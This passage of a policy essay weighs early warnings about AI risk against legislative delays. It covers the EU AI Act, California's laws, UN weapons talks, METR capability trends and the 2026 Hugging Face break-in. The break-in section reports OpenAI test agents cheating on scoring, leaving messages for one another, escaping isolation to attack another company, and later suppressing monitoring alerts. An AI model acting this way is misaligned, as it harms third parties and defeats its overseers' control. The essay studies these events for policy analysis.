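The evidence suggests that one false alarm loses a warner only a little credibility with a general audience that is told the odds. If the heeding rate fell in the same proportion as spending did in the British experiment, about three extra false alarms would lower it from 0.9 to 0.83, still far above the break-even point of 0.68. The result is similar under Trainor and colleagues' steeper estimate, by which a rise of fifty percentage points in the share of false alarms would lower a heeding rate of 0.9 to about 0.77. The same rise would do much more damage to a warner whose audience was already doubtful, lowering a rate of 0.5 to about 0.27.

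The British players did not forget early false alarms, so a researcher who repeated the same warning every year could eventually lose far more than a quarter of their influence. Giving one dated warning, with odds and reasons, risks less credibility than constantly raising the alarm.

These figures all come from students, residents and paid volunteers, not from ministers or legislators, who hear from the same few experts repeatedly and may remember their mistakes better than the public does. Outcome bias among judges and lawyers suggests that training doesn't make people forgiving. The first person to speak probably runs the greatest risk, and losing credibility may hurt their career more than their cause.

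It is less clear whether the loss of credibility spreads to other people who warn. The weather studies can't show this, because nearly all the warnings in each came from a single forecaster. Jones's article shows that some critics hold one person's failed predictions against another. But Coxon reached an enormous audience after years of similar warnings. Jack Clark helped write OpenAI's premature warning about GPT-2, and seven years later he was defending Anthropic's briefings of the US government. A warning can also make the next one easier to give. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reported that Evan Hubinger publicly took his colleague Coxon's side the day after Coxon resigned.

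The answer matters because the worked example assumed that the loss of credibility spreads. If people who lost faith in one warning about AI still listened to warnings about other dangers, warning twice would come out 42 units ahead in the harsher case instead of 39 behind.

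## How long governments take to act on a warning

An early warning is worth some loss of credibility only if it gives governments time they can use. In the worked example, warning at both times did better than waiting if late action could avert less than half the harm. How much late action can avert depends on how quickly governments notice a danger, agree on a response, pass a law, find the staff and tests to apply it, and start enforcing it.

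### Three attempts to make rules

The European Commission published a strategy for AI in April 2018 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The act came into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal. Its first bans applied from February 2025 and its duties for companies that make general-purpose models from August 2025, according to a timetable from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The act gave the Commission no power to fine those companies until August 2026.

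The act's most demanding rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, and were due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the Commission proposed changes on 19 November 2025, and the resulting amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, explains that the rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into products from 2 August 2028. They will take full effect more than seven years after the act was first proposed.

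According to its preamble, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change because the technical standards were late and national governments had been slow to set up the bodies that would supervise companies and assess their systems. The EU took 39 months to turn its proposal into law, and will have taken at least another 40 to get ready to apply the hardest part.

California acted faster by requiring less. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and asked a group of academics for advice. They published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version in June. Wiener then reworked a second bill, SB 53, in line with the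 report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026, 23 months after Wiener introduced the first bill. Companies report incidents to the state's existing emergency services office, and the attorney general can sue those that break the law, so the state did not need to create a regulator.

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, since 2013. That year, after a report by the UN investigator Christof Heyns, the members of a convention on conventional weapons agreed to hold a meeting of experts. According to a timeline from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, members met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a formal group of government experts. In 2018 the group met for ten days and agreed on ten guiding principles. In 2019 it met for seven days and added an eleventh.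 In 2021 it met for 20 days and adopted no substantive report. The group's listed meetings from 2017 to 2023 total 62 days.

On 21 November 2026, the convention's 128 members agreed that the experts should draft an international instrument over the next two years. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the members settled on the word "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate". The members will decide whether the text is binding only after the experts finish it.

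More warning would probably not have sped up these talks. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few countries can block what most want. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law already covered such weapons. Countries can make treaties faster by going ahead without the objectors. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban on landmines outside the same convention, and 122 signed the resulting treaty in December 1997, though the United States, Russia and China did not. An AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers.

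| Step | EU AI Act | California | UN talks on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official study or discussion | 36 months | 9 months, between the veto and the final report | 13 years before drafting |
| Proposal to law in force | 39 months | 23 months, including the veto and the study | No draft before 2027 |
| Law in force to main duties | 12 months for general-purpose models, 40 to 48 for high-risk systems | None | Unknown |

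Suppose the researcher's warning in December 2026 persuaded a legislature to start work on a bill at once. At California's pace, the law would take effect in November 2028, about a year before the researcher's three years were up. At Europe's pace, it would take effect too late, in March 2030, and would not apply to makers of general-purpose models until March 2031. A warning in June 2029 would be too late at either pace.

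Officials can act much faster when they already have the powers they need, as the US Treasury secretary did when he called in the bank chiefs over Mythos. So late action could still prevent much of the harm if existing powers are enough, but probably very little if a government first has to pass a law and build an institution.

These delays vary. Governments sometimes act quickly after an incident, and the EU passed its postponement in only eight months. But a law that relieves companies of an upcoming duty is easier to pass quickly than one that imposes a new duty.

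### Ten doublings in three years

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

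The best public models can now complete tasks that would take a person up to about 27 hours. If this time horizon kept doubling about every 3.6 months, it would double ten times, growing 1,024-fold, while legislators spent 36 months on a law. Models could then complete tasks that need nearly 14 years of a person's full-time work.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The second row of this table uses seven months, roughly the pace up to early 2025:

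| Doubling time | Growth in 23 months (California) | Growth in 36 months | Growth in 39 months (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 84-fold | 1,024-fold | about 1,800-fold |
| 7 months | 10-fold | 35-fold | about 48-fold |

Even at the slower pace, legislators who write rules for the models they know will end up applying them to very different ones. This has already happened in Europe. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT was released, and the proposal had no section on general-purpose models. Legislators had to add one during the negotiations.

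The academics advising California had the same trouble on a smaller scale. In the nine months between the veto and their final report, developers greatly improved their models by having them reason through problems in steps, and OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one comparison. Their report said that evidence about weapons and loss of control had grown in the three months since the draft.

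A thousandfold increase in time horizons would not make AI a thousand times as dangerous, because long tasks are not necessarily harmful and a model that fails half the time may be of limited use to an attacker with only one chance. The trend may also slow down. It should not be extended over the full 79 months between the Commission's proposal and the date when the first high-risk rules apply, because it would imply growth of about four million times, to tasks that would take one person more than 50,000 years.

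Some of the uncertainty in METR's time horizon estimates matters less than it seems. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for doubt about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A change of 10% either way would put growth in time horizons over three years between about 550-fold and 2,200-fold. The time horizons themselves are less certain, since a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short, but at the current pace models gain that much in a little over four months. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. This possible bias remains untested and could change the doubling time itself.

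A more serious objection is that tests overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that the models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would lag about five doublings behind the extrapolations, giving legislators an extra year and a half. But Naam also found that the gap was widening, because the tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, legislators will have considerably more time than METR's trend suggests.

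Legislators can partly keep a law from going out of date as AI advances by letting officials update it. The AI Act, for example, treats a general-purpose model as posing a systemic risk if its developer used more than a set amount of computing power to train it, and the Commission can change that amount without a new law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends going further by letting officials replace the measure itself if it stops being useful. Such powers make a law quicker to revise, but legislators still have to pass the first version.

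### Warnings that took decades

Governments have taken far longer to act on many older dangers. The European Environment Agency published two collections of such cases, *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. In these cases, governments often took 30 to 100 years after the first scientifically based warning to do enough to reduce the harm. The British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain brought in rules to control the dust in 1931 and did not ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999. The United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996, 71 years after the warnings of 1925. The response to CFCs was among the fastest. Two chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, and 13 years later governments agreed to limit them under the Montreal Protocol.

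The US government took about a decade to accept the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but only two more years to turn it into a rule. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, researchers had strong evidence of the link by the early 1950s, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found that smokers had a death rate 52% higher than non-smokers. The US Surgeon General did not formally link smoking to lung cancer until 1964. Two years later, cigarette packets had to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health".

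The rule was also weak. Tobacco companies had lobbied for a single line of text, and they fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every packet. They had spent the previous decade paying for research and public statements that made the science look less certain than it was. Casper and colleagues describe this campaign and several others like it. Lead time helps a rule's opponents as well as its supporters, so if a researcher warns about AI ten years early, companies may use much of that time to organise against whatever the researcher asks for.

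These delays are a poor guide to how long governments usually take, because the agency's editors mostly chose dangers that had proved real and that governments had been slow to deal with. Hansen and Tickner's count of real dangers among alleged false alarms has a similar weakness, because they took their cases from critics' lists. A minister can't use either collection to estimate how likely a new warning is to be right.

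The length of a delay also depends on which warning counts as the first. Deane had good reason for concern in 1898, but most governments would reasonably have wanted more evidence before banning a useful material. In AI, someone could count the delay from 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing said in a lecture that people should expect machines to take control eventually. By that measure, governments are 75 years late. It would be fairer to count from the first warning specific enough to act on, but people with different views about AI will not agree on which warning that was.

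Governments will not necessarily need 30 years to respond to AI. They had to wait decades for illnesses from asbestos and lead to develop, but AI developers can test a new model in weeks, so governments will probably notice AI dangers much sooner. Faster testing will not, however, shorten a legislature's timetable or make it easier for 128 countries to agree.

### Choices that are hard to undo

Waiting may also lock in designs that are hard to change later, as Collingridge warned. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supports this argument with the history of the internet. The internet's first engineers worked for the US Defense Department and designed it for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1976 an academic article documented 339 computer-related crimes, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to improve security.

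In 1988 a student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and within a day had compromised between 5% and 10% of machines online. The government prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses that had let his program spread remained. By the time businesses and the public had moved onto the internet, the original design was hard to replace because so many organisations depended on it.

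The academics conclude that the chance to make good rules for AI may not last either. They are unsure whether fears of the most extreme risks are justified, but say that if they are, doing nothing now would have extremely serious consequences. They also accept that AI differs from the early internet, because developers can test models in isolation and have more control over how people use them.

The history is good evidence that a widely used technology is hard to repair, but weaker evidence of what officials should have done in 1976. They could not have foreseen online banking, and strict security requirements might have kept out some of the people who later made the internet useful. The academics say they focused on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, so their cases were likely to favour acting early. Their damage figures are also hard to reconcile. They put the economic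 cost to the United States at millions of dollars a year, but consumers' losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions.

Rules can be as hard to undo as designs, which is why Clark compared policy to a ratchet. The recent changes to the AI Act are a good test of that claim, because the European Union wrote its rules early and got several wrong. The preamble to the amending regulation lists the corrections. The original definition of a "safety component" was so unclear that it risked counting too many systems as high-risk, so legislators excluded AI that only assists users or improves performance. Since February 2025, every provider and user of AI had also been required to make sure that its staff understood the technology. Legislators found that this duty burdened small firms and did not suit every provider and user, and in July 2026 they replaced it with a requirement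 to support such learning.

The early rules also lacked a specific ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators added one after such systems had become widespread, and it has applied since 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

This supports the view that early rules tend to aim at the wrong things. But it also counts against the ratchet, because legislators loosened the act less than two years after it came into force. They may find it harder to loosen the high-risk rules once those have applied for a decade and agencies exist to enforce them. Some companies have also spent money preparing for duties that were changed or postponed. This is a real cost of acting early, but it's small compared with the harm that researchers who warn of a loss of control have in mind.

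### Preparation without a public alarm

Governments can do some of the slow work without a new law or public alarm. They can hire specialists, buy computing power and develop tests with money they already control. Europe postponed its high-risk rules because this kind of work was late, though officials could have started much of it while legislators were still negotiating the rules.

The United Kingdom, by contrast, set up an institute to test AI models without first passing an AI law. In April 2023 its government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, and by November it had turned the taskforce into what is now the AI Security Institute. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the institute had spent more than two years hiring researchers and building tests, so it was ready to test the model. It could not have assembled such a team in the weeks after the announcement.

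This is the best argument for the researcher to start by privately asking officials for something modest, such as a larger testing budget. If the danger never appears, the government will still have staff who understand AI and can judge the next warning. The request also takes effect in months, so it is useful even if the researcher has one year rather than the expected three.

But quiet preparation may still depend on public concern. The UK announced its taskforce a month after the open letter calling for a pause on developing more powerful AI, when newspapers were full of warnings. Ministers might have funded it without those warnings, but nobody can show that they would have. Preparation that few voters know about is also easy to cut, as the staff losses at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, showed.

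## Whether clear evidence brings action: the events of 2026

People who would wait for clear evidence of danger assume that the evidence will come in time and that institutions will act on it. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and the five months that followed are the best test so far of both assumptions.

### The July break-in

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It relaxed its usual safeguards and ran tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep off the internet and apart from one another. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, and by 11 July they were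 running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) said that people had until then believed one or two agents were responsible.

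The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in to help the others. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

Wijk and his colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week in July. How OpenAI handled the earlier signs matters more to anyone relying on a demonstration of danger to prompt action. By OpenAI's account, an internal team saw in late May that agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents caused an outage, and security staff cleared the agents' message board while repairing the damage, without understanding what it was. The tests resumed, and the agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July.

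Hugging Face detected the intruders itself. It reported them to law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

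People learned of the demonstration partly by luck, because a victim with weaker defences might have taken much longer to notice the agents. Some evidence also stays inside companies. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

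### From the break-in to the December deadlines

OpenAI locked away the model most responsible and delayed some of its training. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary, but did not yet ask any company to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

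Congress took up the matter in September. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and planned a subcommittee investigation. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a closed-door briefing for colleagues with Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) also reports that OpenAI began urging Congress on 9 September to pass mandatory national safety requirements. Amodei called for slower progress the same month, and Altman and Musk responded favourably.

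On 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. But on 29 September he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised internal controls and outside audits. On 4 October he announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and it had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

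This table counts the months from 11 July:

| Step | Date | Months after the break-in | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' open letter | 28 July | 0.6 | Nobody |
| Letters and briefings in Congress | September | About 2 | Nobody |
| Company heads call for rules or a slowdown | September | About 2 | Nobody |
| California enacts two AI audit laws | By mid-September | About 2 | A state agency and, later, auditors |
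| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | 2 to 3 | Nobody, since it has not passed |
| White House accord | 29 September | 2.6 | Nobody; voluntary |
| California's subpoena to OpenAI | 30 September | 2.7 | OpenAI |
| White House task force | 4 October | 2.8 | No company |
| California's lawsuit | 16 November | 4.2 | OpenAI, if a court agrees |
| Deadline to hire outside auditors | 31 December | 5.7 | Nobody; voluntary |

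By early December, none of these steps had produced a federal rule that an AI company must obey. The bill to ban superintelligence would have created one. The first step to bind a developer was the subpoena, which California's attorney general could issue under powers he already had.

California's two new laws are binding but slow. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations by 1 January 2028 to assess the risks of new advanced models. AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. If METR's time horizons keep growing at their current pace, AI will be able to complete tasks about three times as long by the December deadline as it could at the time of the break-in, and about thirty times as long by January 2028.

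### The case that waiting worked

Several of the people who acted said the break-in had moved them. Altman had been a leading advocate of fast progress. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and began to speak of pacing development so that society could strengthen its defences. Hawley called OpenAI's test and its response "reckless". *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the attack, which he later called "entirely foreseeable".

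The demonstration also seems to have reached people whom warnings had not. Emil Michael, the Defense Department official who rejected Coxon's warning in September, became a vice chair of the White House task force. An official doesn't need to believe that AI could cause human extinction to worry about agents that hack other companies. One advantage of waiting for an incident is that people who disagree about the ultimate danger can still agree about what has just happened.

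The break-in alone does not explain why Trump acted at the end of September. He made the "hoax" remark almost eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and signed the accord fifteen days later. He may have seen no contradiction, since someone can dismiss the idea that AI will destroy humanity and still want companies to control their agents.

Trump was also under other pressure by then. Anthropic had reported that its agents had also broken into other companies' systems, and Republicans faced midterm elections on 3 November amid local opposition to data centres. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump described the accord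 as "a form of protection" but did not say what had persuaded him that protection was needed.

In Congress, a warning may have done more than the incident to prompt action. LaCasse cites a report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, and that people with knowledge of the talks gave Coxon's resignation as the main reason. Coxon resigned seven weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, and he offered an insider's judgement rather than new test results. But the senators had spent those weeks reading about rogue agents, so they may have taken him more seriously than they would have in June. Representative Bill Foster gave a different reason for wanting a special committee on AI, saying that AI was consistently among the top issues voters raised with him.

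These statements are weak evidence about motives, because a politician who wants to regulate AI has good reason to cite the latest incident even if something else persuaded them.

### What earlier warnings had prepared

The employees' letter appeared only a week after OpenAI's disclosure, which left little time for people at rival companies to agree on a new idea and collect more than 1,200 signatures. Its text suggests that much of the thinking was older. The letter, reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, opens with the prospect of companies automating AI research rather than with the break-in. In June, Anthropic had published research arguing that the world lacked the tools to pace that kind of progress deliberately, and the letter makes the same point in almost the same words.

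Other proposals also predated the events of 2026. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made developers hire outside auditors, and two years later six companies promised to do so. Legislators had introduced both of California's new audit laws in early 2025. METR and Redwood already had people who could read agents' transcripts and judge what had gone wrong, so OpenAI could bring in outside investigators within weeks. If nobody had worried about AI agents before July 2026, the companies and the White House would first have had to work out what to ask for.

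The federal government had also begun to act before the break-in. The weakened order that Trump signed on 2 June encouraged developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The administration had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. It had also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it, because officials thought its abilities were similar to those of the Anthropic models.

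These restrictions were tougher than anything the White House did in the five months after the break-in. Officials imposed them because of what the models could do, before any agent had attacked Hugging Face. This is the best evidence from 2026 against waiting for an accident. It is less clear whether it supports early warning in the usual sense, because officials were responding to working models rather than a suggestive test result.

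Preparation does not explain everything. Axios points out that a decade of warnings about AI safety had not produced such a reckoning in the industry. Companies tightened their safeguards only after the break-in, so the warnings alone were not enough. Bonta's lawsuit also required little foresight about AI, because it relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

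### A mild response to a small harm

The White House steps look weak compared with what people had asked for. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord is one page long, and that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

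The dates agreed on 3 December make the promises more definite but leave much open. Each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, but Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no deadline has been given for the auditors to finish. The companies also agreed to form internal safety teams by the same date and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, these standards are "internal", and the companies will only "aim" to have a committee of independent directors review their compliance by the end of January.

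The employees had asked above all for an international effort. But Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The government's framework for reviewing new models was still secret in September. That month, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than two dozen advocates urged the president to publish it. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) campaigns for AI safeguards.

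The president also did less than OpenAI said it wanted. The company asked Congress for mandatory rules in September, then signed a voluntary accord at the end of the month. It may have wanted a national law mainly to avoid a different one in every state. Even so, lack of evidence can't explain why the accord was voluntary, since OpenAI was responsible for the break-in and was publicly asking for something stronger. Political alliances may have contributed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, though this does not show that the money influenced the accord.

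California's lawsuit could have much more force, because Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and to take away any profits from the alleged violations. Such an order would impose the first binding limits on an AI company to come directly from the break-in, though probably not soon. The civil penalties are small, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. A thousand proven violations by both would cost them $5 million, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding.

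The best defence of these modest steps is that the break-in did limited harm. The agents gained access to five customer datasets at Hugging Face, and the company found no effect on other customers' models or applications. The agents were trying to cheat on a test rather than gain power, and OpenAI stopped them once it noticed. So the break-in was not the loss of control that the researcher with the one-in-ten estimate fears. Five months is also a short time for lawmaking, even at California's pace, and the accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations".

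This defence does little to support waiting. If governments respond in proportion to the harm already done, they will adopt strong rules only after a serious disaster. The events of 2026 fit the worked example's 90% heeding rate for late warnings fairly well, because almost every institution did something. But hiring an auditor with no deadline for the audit would probably avert very little harm, and in the example, averting so little harm favoured warning at both times.

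### One year in one country

The record can't show how much of the response came from the break-in and how much from earlier warnings. Separating them would require comparing the United States with a similar country that had the same incident without years of previous debate, and no such country exists. Within four months of the break-in, a well-known researcher had resigned in alarm, the head of a leading company had called for a slowdown, and the United States had held an election. Any of these could also have changed what officials did.

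The events of 2026 weaken the most confident versions of both views. Clear evidence did not quickly produce binding national rules, but it led to an investigation, a lawsuit and commitments with dates attached. The suspension of Anthropic's models shows that a government can act firmly before an accident if it already has the power and finds the evidence convincing. All of this happened under one president with strong views on regulation, so another government might have done much more, or less, with the same information.

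### Whether small incidents dull later alarm

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a warning incident will move the world to act. In *The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early. Others rightly dismiss it because the technology of the time is harmless, but they keep dismissing the same concern after the technology has improved. The name comes from Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's language models was sentient.

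Their examples include Bing's chatbot writing about engineering deadly viruses, models deceiving the researchers who were testing them, and a model that tried to edit its own code to get more time for a task. They write that people once expected such events to serve as warning signs, but that the world did nothing.

The argument is awkward for supporters of early warning, including its authors, who use it to show that nobody should count on a later incident to bring action. If early alarms about weak systems teach people to ignore later ones, that is also a reason not to raise the early alarms.

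The public reaction to events in 2026 mostly contradicts the idea that early alarms make people dismiss later ones. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of smaller incidents across all the major AI companies before the July attack. Legislators, company heads and the press still treated the attack as serious, and Coxon's warning still found an enormous audience. Early alarms therefore don't always make people dismiss later ones, but they may still make people less alarmed. The July attack was much larger than the earlier incidents, and it might have caused more alarm if people had not heard of them.

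OpenAI's conduct fits the argument better. Its staff were used to models cheating on tests. The company calls fighting this a "constant effort" and says it fixes most of the cases it observes. People with that experience might easily mistake a new kind of cheating for the kind they already knew. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

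Part of this failure has a simpler explanation. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board that another team had noticed in May. If so, they cannot have grown tired of warnings about it. A company could fix this by making sure such reports reach the people in charge, but it would need a different remedy if those people had heard the reports and stopped caring.

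The argument probably works best for claims nobody can check. No test could settle whether Lemoine was right, so people could easily laugh at him and just as easily dismiss whoever came next. A break-in leaves records and a victim, so investigators can establish what happened even if the public has lost interest.

The next incident of about the same size will be a better test. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it should cause less concern than the July attack did. There are already hints of how that might happen. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. When California sued in November, a company spokesperson replied that the state appeared to be singling OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The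 reply may be fair, but if every company has the same problem, people may come to think of it as normal.
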